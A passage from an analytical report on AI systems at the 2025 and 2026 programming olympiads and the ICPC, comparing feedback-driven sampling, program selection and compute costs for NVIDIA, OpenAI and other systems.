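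Both final scores, from 50 submissions with feedback, are within eight points of Score@200, which uses 200 submissions without feedback. However, GenCorrect generated up to 1,000 programs per problem, so Score@1000 would be a fairer comparison, but the paper does not report it. If scores kept rising at their average rate between one and 200 samples, Score@1000 would be about 513 for Nano-CC and 566 for Ultra-CC. These estimates may be too high, because the curves have to flatten as they approach 600.

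Some of the gain between rounds one and five also comes from the 40 submissions per problem that the later rounds add. By the same straight-line estimate, going from 10 random submissions to 50 would add about 52 points for Nano-CC and 61 for Ultra-CC without any feedback, which is about half of Nano-CC's gain and two-fifths of Ultra-CC's. Ficek and colleagues do not report a five-round run without scores or earlier programs in the prompt, which would measure the effect of feedback directly.

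Overall, GenCorrect scored about 50 points more than the estimate for 50 random submissions, with both models. GenCluster gained 147 points over random submissions through selection alone, but it chose from up to 195,000 programs, compared with 6,000 for GenCorrect. The models also differed, so these figures do not show which approach makes better use of a given number of samples.

Ficek and colleagues suggest that Ultra-CC gained more than Nano-CC because it has a stronger pool of programs and uses feedback better. The evidence for better use of feedback is weak. Ultra-CC finished 34 points ahead of Nano-CC, less than its 44-point lead at Score@200, where there is no feedback. Its first round was also unusually poor, about 47 points below the estimate for ten random programs, so part of its larger gain was probably recovery from that low start.

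### Subtask scores and yes-or-no verdicts

Feedback helped less on the 2025 ICPC World Finals, where the judge only accepts or rejects a program. Nano-CC solved an average of 8.6 of the 12 problems in the first round, and feedback raised that to 9.4. Ultra-CC rose from 9.0 to 9.6 after two rounds and then stopped improving.

The fourth-placed team, the last to win gold, solved nine problems. But GenCorrect would do badly in a tie, because a problem that it solves in the second round already has ten rejected submissions, which add 200 minutes to its time.

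Ficek and colleagues suggest that the models levelled off sooner because a yes-or-no verdict contains less information than a set of subtask scores. If 99% of submissions to a hard problem fail, a verdict provides only 0.08 bits of information on average, compared with one bit when passing and failing are equally likely. An IOI submission receives a separate result for each subtask, and the 2025 problems had 6.5 subtasks on average. These results overlap, since a program that solves a hard subtask usually solves the easier ones too, but they still show roughly how much of the problem a program solved.

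The scores also determine which programs the model receives next. When every submission to an ICPC problem fails, all ten have the same score, even if one is a single bug away from being correct. GenCorrect then selects among them using simple checks on the code, and these checks may well leave out the best one.

Part of the difference may have nothing to do with information. An IOI score rises whenever the model solves one more subtask, while an ICPC total rises only when it solves a whole problem. There was also less left to gain at the ICPC, because the models had already solved about three-quarters of the problems in the first round. But even as a share of what was missing after that round, the gains were smaller:

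| Share of missing points or problems gained after round one | Nano-CC | Ultra-CC |
|---|---|---|
| IOI 2025 | 45% | 62% |
| ICPC 2025 | 24% | 20% |

A better test would use the IOI problems for both conditions. The model would receive feedback only on whether each program earned full marks, while the researchers still counted the program's subtask points. If the gains shrank, the cause would have to be the missing information.

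### The two Nemotron-Cascade systems

GenCorrect waits for ten scores before it writes new programs. An earlier NVIDIA system, described in *Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025), updates its prompts more often. Its 14-billion-parameter model, Nemotron-Cascade-14B, works on one subtask at a time and writes 20 programs for it. The software removes responses without code and programs that fail the sample tests, then submits one of the remaining programs.

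If the program fails, the next prompt for that subtask contains its code and the judge's verdict. Wang and colleagues limit the prompt to the five latest failures to keep the model from focusing too much on its early attempts. On problems with partial scores, the prompt contains up to three of the highest-scoring programs instead. Once a program solves a subtask, the system also adds it to the prompts for the problem's other subtasks, since the same idea may work under different input limits.

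The system uses 20 programs for each submission, so the limit of 50 submissions allows at most 1,000 programs per problem, the same as GenCorrect. The system scored 343.37 on the 2025 olympiad, five points above the silver threshold.

Its best result relative to other systems was on the problem Triples, where it scored 90.37. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale scored 82 and OpenAI's 2025 system scored 75.29, although both scored far higher overall. Triples includes a subtask that gives partial credit for how good an answer the program constructs, and Wang and colleagues attribute the result to repeated refinement. This is plausible, because partial scores show whether each change improved the construction. A single problem is limited evidence, but the successor system also did well on Triples, scoring 88.53.

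Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) present that successor in *Nemotron-Cascade 2*. The model has 30 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active per token, and writes 40 programs per round. It scored 439.28 on the 2025 olympiad, clearing the gold threshold by just under one point. It earned full marks on two problems but only 39 and 28.75 on its two weakest. When Ficek and colleagues tested the same model with one program per problem, it averaged about 223 points, so the repeated rounds nearly doubled its score.

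The number of submissions this took is less clear. Wang and colleagues allow up to 50 rounds per problem and state that they made no more than 50 submissions to each. Yang and colleagues allow up to 50 rounds per subtask, so a problem with six subtasks could use 300 submissions if every round ended in one. They describe the system as working under the IOI's official rules, which implies that it scored 439.28 within the submission limit, but they do not report how many submissions it made.

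The number of programs is ambiguous for the same reason. Yang and colleagues report reaching 439.28 within 2,000 generations, which they calculate as 40 programs times 50 rounds. Since the 50 rounds are per subtask, a problem with six subtasks could take up to 12,000 generations.

The paper also reports that a score of 507.66 is achievable within 5,000 generations. At 40 programs per round, 5,000 generations would take 125 rounds, but only 50 are allowed. The system could have stayed within 50 rounds by writing 100 programs in each, but the paper does not say whether it did, or whether the score was obtained within the submission limit. The 507.66 should therefore not be ranked against submitted scores such as Ultra-CC's 502.0.

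Yang and colleagues used a simpler method for the 2025 ICPC World Finals. They generated up to 1,000 programs per problem, filtered them and submitted those that remained. They don't mention using the judge's feedback. The model solved 10 of the 12 problems, eight of them within 100 submissions. The other two it solved took more than 100 submissions each, which would add over 30 hours of penalty time per problem at the ICPC. The result is closer to a score with unlimited submissions than to what a team could achieve in the contest.

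The scores on the 2025 olympiad do not reveal which kind of feedback works best:

| System | Programs behind each submission | What the model sees after a failure | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Cascade-14B | 20 | failed programs with verdicts, programs for solved subtasks | 343.37 |
| Nemotron-Cascade 2 | 40, if each round ends in one submission | failed programs with verdicts, programs for solved subtasks | 439.28 |
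| Nano-CC with GenCorrect | 20 | selected programs with subtask scores | 468.2 |
| Ultra-CC with GenCorrect | 20 | selected programs with subtask scores | 502.0 |

Nano-CC and Nemotron-Cascade 2 come from the same base model and are the same size, but Nano-CC already led by about 68 points with one program per problem. With feedback, it led by only 29 points. The smaller lead gives no reason to think GenCorrect's prompts are better, and the full verdicts in the Nemotron-Cascade prompts may be more useful than scores alone. A fair comparison would test both kinds of prompt on the same model.

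Updating the prompt after every submission is also hard in a live contest. Fifty rounds in a five-hour session leave six minutes per round, even if the system works on all three of the day's problems at once. The Ultra-CC model trained on GLM-5.2 solutions generates about 84,000 tokens per sample on average, so it would need to generate more than 230 tokens per second to finish an average sample in time. With five one-hour rounds, about 23 tokens per second would be enough.

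### The live run at the 2026 olympiad

The 2026 olympiad took place in Tashkent from 9 to 15 August, with nearly 400 contestants from more than 90 countries and regions, according to People's Daily's *China wins 3 golds, 1 silver at informatics Olympiad* (2026). Ficek and colleagues ran a version of Ultra-CC during the two five-hour sessions, before the organisers made the problems public. The system submitted solutions through the contest's platform, under the same limits as the contestants. It could run code locally but had no internet access.

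The system followed the standard GenCorrect procedure for the first four rounds. In the fifth, it wrote 1,000 programs per problem instead of 200 and chose the last ten submissions by running the programs on generated inputs. Ficek and colleagues made this change because scores on the 2025 problems had begun to level off in the later rounds, so another 200 programs seemed unlikely to add much. They also had only one live attempt and wanted to use all the available computing power. Over the five rounds, the system could write up to 1,800 programs per problem, or 10,800 for the contest.

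It scored 535.4 out of 600, 174 points above the gold threshold of 361.12. The best human contestant, Xu Qiwen of China, scored 498.27, a figure that People's Daily also reports. Ficek and colleagues know of no earlier AI system that outscored the top human on an IOI problem set. OpenAI's system had come sixth the year before.

The run was unofficial and unsupervised, and the score does not appear in the official rankings. The system had the same time and submission limits as human contestants, but it ran on hundreds of GPUs. Ficek and colleagues note that resources were not equal.

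After the contest, they ran the standard five-round procedure five more times on the same problems. The scores averaged 521.72 and ranged from 495.0 to 545.8. All five runs were at least 133 points above the gold threshold, so the gold-level result did not depend on luck.

The lead over the best human is less secure. The weakest run scored three points less than Xu, so a single live attempt with the standard procedure could have fallen short. The average was still 23 points higher than Xu's 498.27. Judging by the range, the standard error of that average is about 10 points, so the system would probably beat Xu in most runs.

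The gap between the system and the best human also depends on the year. With GenCorrect, Ultra-CC averaged 502.0 on the 2025 problems, 89 points below that year's top contestant. In 2026, its average was about 20 points higher, while the top human score was 93 points lower. Some of the system's improvement probably came from better training data, because the 2026 model was trained on GLM-5.2's solutions instead of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's. But most of the change in the gap came from the drop in the human score, which suggests that the 2026 problems were much harder for people but not much harder for the model.

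## What the compute costs and where it is best spent

The IOI limits submissions and time but not the number of computers a system uses, so similar scores can take very different amounts of compute. Samadi and colleagues report that drawing 5,000 samples for each of 39 subtasks used about 7.3 billion tokens, or 37,000 per program, and that ranking the clusters used another 7.3 billion.

### GenCluster's bill

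The dollar cost depends on who runs the model, because the weights of gpt-oss-120b are public and any company with the hardware can sell access at its own price. At a flat $1 per million tokens, the 14.6 billion tokens would cost $14,600, and at 20 cents they would cost $2,920. Providers usually charge less for input tokens than for output tokens, and Samadi and colleagues do not separate the two. The difference matters mostly for the tournament, where the judge's input for every comparison includes a problem and two programs.

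Ranking uses as much compute as writing the programs because there are so many games. A subtask can have at most 5,000 clusters. Each cluster is in ten games, and each game compares two clusters, so there are at most 25,000 games per subtask and 975,000 in all. A game therefore used at least 7,500 tokens on average. With only 1,000 clusters per subtask, it would have used about 37,000 tokens, as many as writing a program.

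The other steps take less compute. The model writes 200 generators and validators per subtask, which would add about 4% to the compute used to generate solutions if they were as long as the solutions. Running up to 195,000 programs on 100 inputs each takes up to 19.5 million runs, but ordinary processors can do them. At a tenth of a second per run, they would take about 540 processor-hours.

### What each tenfold increase buys

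GenCluster's submitted score rose by an average of 57 points for each tenfold increase in samples. The table assumes that programs have the same average length at every pool size, and it leaves out ranking:

| Samples per subtask | Tokens to generate them | Submitted score | Extra tokens per point gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 73 million | 332.27 | |
| 500 | 730 million | 374.69 | 15 million |
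| 5,000 | 7.3 billion | 446.75 | 91 million |

The second tenfold increase gained 72 points, compared with 42 for the first, though the last score comes from a single run. Each point gained in the second increase still took about six times as many tokens as each point in the first.

The final 29 points, which took the score past the gold threshold, were the most expensive. If ranking costs grow in proportion to the number of samples, the step from 1,000 samples to 5,000 accounts for four-fifths of the total cost. At $1 per million tokens, moving from silver to gold cost about $11,700, or $400 a point.

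Much of this money went on easy subtasks that did not need 5,000 samples. If 50 samples were enough for 25 of the 39 subtasks, drawing 5,000 only for the other 14 would reduce the total from 195,000 programs to about 71,000. In a contest, the system could start with a few samples per subtask and draw more only where the judge's scores show that points are still missing.

### Dividing one budget

A developer can use extra tokens to generate more samples, generate longer ones, rank them more thoroughly or revise them more times. For GenCluster, the first ten tournament games per cluster were clearly a good use of tokens. Majority voting on the same pool scored 133 points less, while doubling the number of samples would add only about 17 points at the average rate. Games beyond the first ten added little, so another 7.3 billion tokens would be better used to generate and rank 2,500 more samples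 per subtask, which might add ten points.

Raising the cap on generation length can take little extra compute, because only samples that reach the old cap use more tokens. Suppose 5% of GenCluster's samples had reached the cap of 120,000 tokens and the model could have continued to 240,000. Generation would then use at most 16% more tokens. Using those tokens for extra samples instead would gain about four points, so the higher cap would need to gain more than that. gpt-oss-120b could not generate longer samples because it was already at its architectural limit. Qwen3's score stopped rising at about 48,000 tokens, so a lower cap would free tokens for other uses.

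Rounds of revision use fewer tokens per point. The last four rounds of GenCorrect on the 2025 olympiad added 158 points. If later programs are as long as Ultra-CC's average single sample, those rounds used about 430 million tokens, or 2.7 million per point. Some of those points came from 40 more submissions per problem, which GenCluster had already used. Rounds also take time, because each one can start only after the previous round has been scored.

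*Extending Test-Time Scaling* uses Gemini 2.5 Pro to compare these options, which it calls context scaling (a longer answer), batch scaling (more answers in parallel) and turn scaling (more rounds of revision). All the methods below except the first used 15 answers per problem. The IOI scores are the ones given earlier. The other column covers five problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), with five attempts at each.

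| Method | IOI points | IMO attempts solved, out of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 77.0 | 8 |
| 15 answers in parallel | 93.4 | 12 |
| 15 rounds of one answer | not tested | 14 |
| Three rounds of five answers | 171.7 | 16 |

In every row, the model had to choose its final answer without official scores. On the IMO problems, using 15 answers helped, but the differences between 12, 14 and 16 successes could easily be chance. On the IOI problems, three rounds beat parallel answers by 78 points, but almost half of that lead came from one problem, Triples, on which Nemotron-Cascade's repeated revision also did well. Revision alone was not tested, so it is unclear whether the combination mattered or whether revising one program for 15 rounds would have done as well.

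The same work also increased each quantity separately on three of the IMO problems, up to 32,000 tokens, 30 parallel answers or ten rounds. Accuracy rose and then levelled off for each quantity, and voting among 30 answers did worse than voting among 15. This is a reason to divide a token budget among the three, since once one has levelled off, using more tokens on another would probably raise accuracy more. The best division is less certain. Five answers per round did better than two or eight, but each setting had only 15 attempts, so a few lucky answers could change that order.

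### Buying speed at the 2026 olympiad

In a live contest, time can be a tighter limit than money. For the 2026 olympiad, Ficek and colleagues had up to 760 NVIDIA GB300 GPUs at once. Using all of them for both five-hour sessions would take 7,600 GPU-hours, so the compute would cost at most $7,600 for each dollar of the hourly price per GPU.

They also made the model faster at some cost in quality. Quantization stores a model's numbers with fewer bits, in this case mostly four instead of 16, so the GPU has less data to move for each token. They combined it with multi-token prediction, in which the model guesses several tokens ahead and then checks the guesses together. They measured both on the 2025 problems:

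| Configuration | Score@1, as a share of 600 points | Tokens per second per GPU |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 59.4% | 199.1 |
| 4-bit | 53.5% | 345.9 |
| 4-bit with multi-token prediction | 52.9% | 698.5 |
| Live configuration | 52.8% | 736.8 |

The live configuration also stored the model's working memory of earlier tokens in eight bits. It scored 6.6 percentage points lower, or about 40 points out of 600, and ran 3.7 times as fast. Nearly all the loss came with quantization, which made the model only 1.7 times as fast. Multi-token prediction then doubled the speed and lowered the score by 0.6 percentage points, which may be noise. The published results do not include a 16-bit model with multi-token prediction. If multi-token prediction also doubled that model's speed, it would have produced about 400 tokens per second with almost no loss in score.

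Drawing 3.7 times as many samples makes up for the 40 points lost to quantization if the model gains more than about 70 points per tenfold increase in samples. The earlier Ultra-CC, trained on DeepSeek-V4-Flash's solutions, gained 87 points per tenfold increase between one and 200 samples. At that rate, the extra samples would add about 50 points, slightly more than the loss. However, quantization might lower the score by a different amount with 200 samples than with one.

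The GPU count, 760, also looks high for the number of tokens. In the last round of each session, the system wrote up to 3,000 programs, or about 250 million tokens at the model's average length. Generating them in an hour at the measured speeds would take about 95 GPUs with the live configuration, or 350 with the 16-bit model. The longest samples probably explain much of the difference. A 250,000-token sample has to be generated at about 70 tokens per second to finish in an hour, and a GPU generates each sample faster when it works on fewer at a time. Some of the GPUs may therefore have been used to shorten the wait, leaving spare capacity for more programs.

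### Training smaller models for longer

A developer who knows that a model will answer each question many times can also plan for this during training. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) treats training and sampling as one problem. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, and generating one token takes about 2N. A model half the size can therefore generate twice as many answers of the same length with the same compute.

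A common rule, named after DeepMind's model Chinchilla, is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter. It is meant to produce the best model for a given training budget and doesn't account for the compute needed to use the model. Roberts and colleagues fitted two formulas, one for a measure of error and one for pass@k, to 106 models with 5 million to 901 million parameters. Under both formulas, the best choice is a much smaller model trained on far more data than the rule suggests.

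Roberts and colleagues checked this by comparing models with equal training budgets and equal sampling budgets. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, a model with 37 million parameters reached a pass@k of 49.9%, while the best model chosen in the usual way had 455 million parameters and reached 27.3%. The budgets work out to about 115 billion training tokens and 27 samples per question for the small model, and about 9 billion tokens and two samples for the large one. Smaller models trained for longer did better on all eight tasks. They also did better on the three tasks for which the researchers trained the models further, although the recommended sizes there were slightly less extreme.

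The tasks were short and simple, and every model had fewer than a billion parameters. Because the comparison uses pass@k, it also leaves out the work of finding the correct sample. Under a submission limit, a smaller model that writes correct programs less often would lose some of its advantage.

Judging by active parameters, one sample from NVIDIA's Ultra-CC contest model takes about as much computation as 18 samples of the same length from its smaller Nano-CC. With 200 samples per problem, Nano-CC scored 461 with unlimited submissions. The same compute would be enough for 11 Ultra-CC samples, which would score about 395 by linear interpolation between its results at one and 200 samples. But when both models generated the same number of programs and had 50 submissions with feedback, Ultra-CC scored 502.0 and Nano-CC 468.2. The larger model makes sense when submissions and time are scarcer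 than compute, as they were in the 2026 run.

Contest training also takes compute. It more than doubled Nano's one-sample score, but required 1.2 million worked solutions. If these averaged 50,000 tokens, writing them took 60 billion tokens, about four times as many as GenCluster used in total. A developer only has to do this once, so it is easier to justify for a model that will attempt thousands of problems than for one olympiad.

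### How stronger models reduce the bill

All the systems in this table have a reported score for the 2025 olympiad within the submission limit:

| System | Programs | Tokens generated or used in ranking | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenCluster | up to 195,000 | 14.6 billion | 446.75 |
| Nano-CC with GenCorrect | up to 6,000 | at most about 1.5 billion | 468.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 3,000 | at most about 0.4 billion | 492 |
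| Ultra-CC with GenCorrect | up to 6,000 | about 0.5 billion | 502.0 |
| OpenAI's system | not disclosed | not disclosed | 533.29 |

The figure for Ultra-CC uses its average sample length. The two maximums assume that every program reached a token cap, which for Nano-CC is the cap from its training. The three systems between GenCluster and OpenAI's scored higher than GenCluster with about a tenth as many tokens or fewer. But the computation per token differs between models. Ultra-CC's run used at least six times as much computation as Nano-CC's, although it generated fewer tokens than Nano-CC's maximum.

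OpenAI's earlier systems followed the same pattern. On the 2024 olympiad, o3 scored 183 points more than o1-ioi with about 1,000 samples per problem instead of 10,000 per subtask. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* also gives their ratings on Codeforces, which rise as a competitor does better against others, as in chess:

| System | Codeforces rating |
|---|---|
| o1-ioi | 1807 |
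| o1-ioi, rejecting programs that fail the public examples | 2092 |
| o1-ioi with its full selection pipeline | 2214 |
| o3 | 2724 |

Checking the public examples takes almost no compute and accounted for 285 of the 407 points that o1-ioi gained from selection. The rest of the pipeline added 122. o3 scored another 510 points higher without that pipeline. Using fewer samples may not reduce compute proportionally, because o3 often writes and runs its own tests while reasoning, so each sample includes some of the work that o1-ioi's pipeline did between samples. OpenAI did not publish the average length of either model's samples.

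At the 2025 ICPC World Finals, OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems with 20 submissions, nine of them for the hardest problem. OpenAI's Rohaninejad, quoted by Willison, said that GPT-5 answered 11 correctly and that the company had trained no model specifically for the contest. The best human team solved 11. TechRepublic's *OpenAI and Google DeepMind Outshine Students at World's Top Coding Contest* reports that Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved ten. OpenAI's system chose which programs to submit, so the submission count doesn't show whether it generated 20 programs or 20,000.

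Very hard problems can still take a strong system hours. In 2026, OpenAI entered an exhibition match at the AtCoder World Tour Finals, a contest for leading competitive programmers that OpenAI sponsored. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) reports that its system solved all five problems in the algorithm division and scored 8,300 points, against 4,300 for the best human. The maximum score was 8,300, based on the point values in AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm*. The contest lasted seven hours, and there were two problems that none of the 12 human finalists solved, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026).

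The system solved the first three problems quickly, but problem D took about three hours and several attempts, and E took longer. Borys Minaiev, who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, said that the system consisted of a model comparable to GPT-5.6 and a small program for scaling up test-time compute. In tests on earlier contests, it had usually solved everything in under an hour. AtCoder judged programs during the contest and used wrong attempts only to break ties, so repeated tries on D and E could not lower the system's score.

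### What OpenAI's undisclosed compute leaves unknown

OpenAI's system scored 533.29 at the 2025 olympiad, 87 points above GenCluster's score. About half the difference came from the fifth problem, on which OpenAI's system scored 65 and GenCluster 22.09. Swisher Post's *OpenAI scores gold in one of the world's top programming competitions* reports that the system competed in an online track for AI systems, under the same time and submission limits as the human contestants. We can't tell from those limits how many programs the system wrote, how long it reasoned or how many machines it used.

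The score therefore does not show whether OpenAI had a better method or used more compute. At its average rate of 57 points per tenfold increase in tokens, GenCluster would need about 33 times as many tokens, or nearly 500 billion, to gain the 87 points that separate it from OpenAI's 533.29. But Ultra-CC came within 32 points of OpenAI's score with about half a billion tokens, so either kind of system could have produced that score. Without knowing how much compute OpenAI used, it is also impossible to say whether its compute per point fell between 2024 and 2025, when its submitted score rose from 213 to 533.29.
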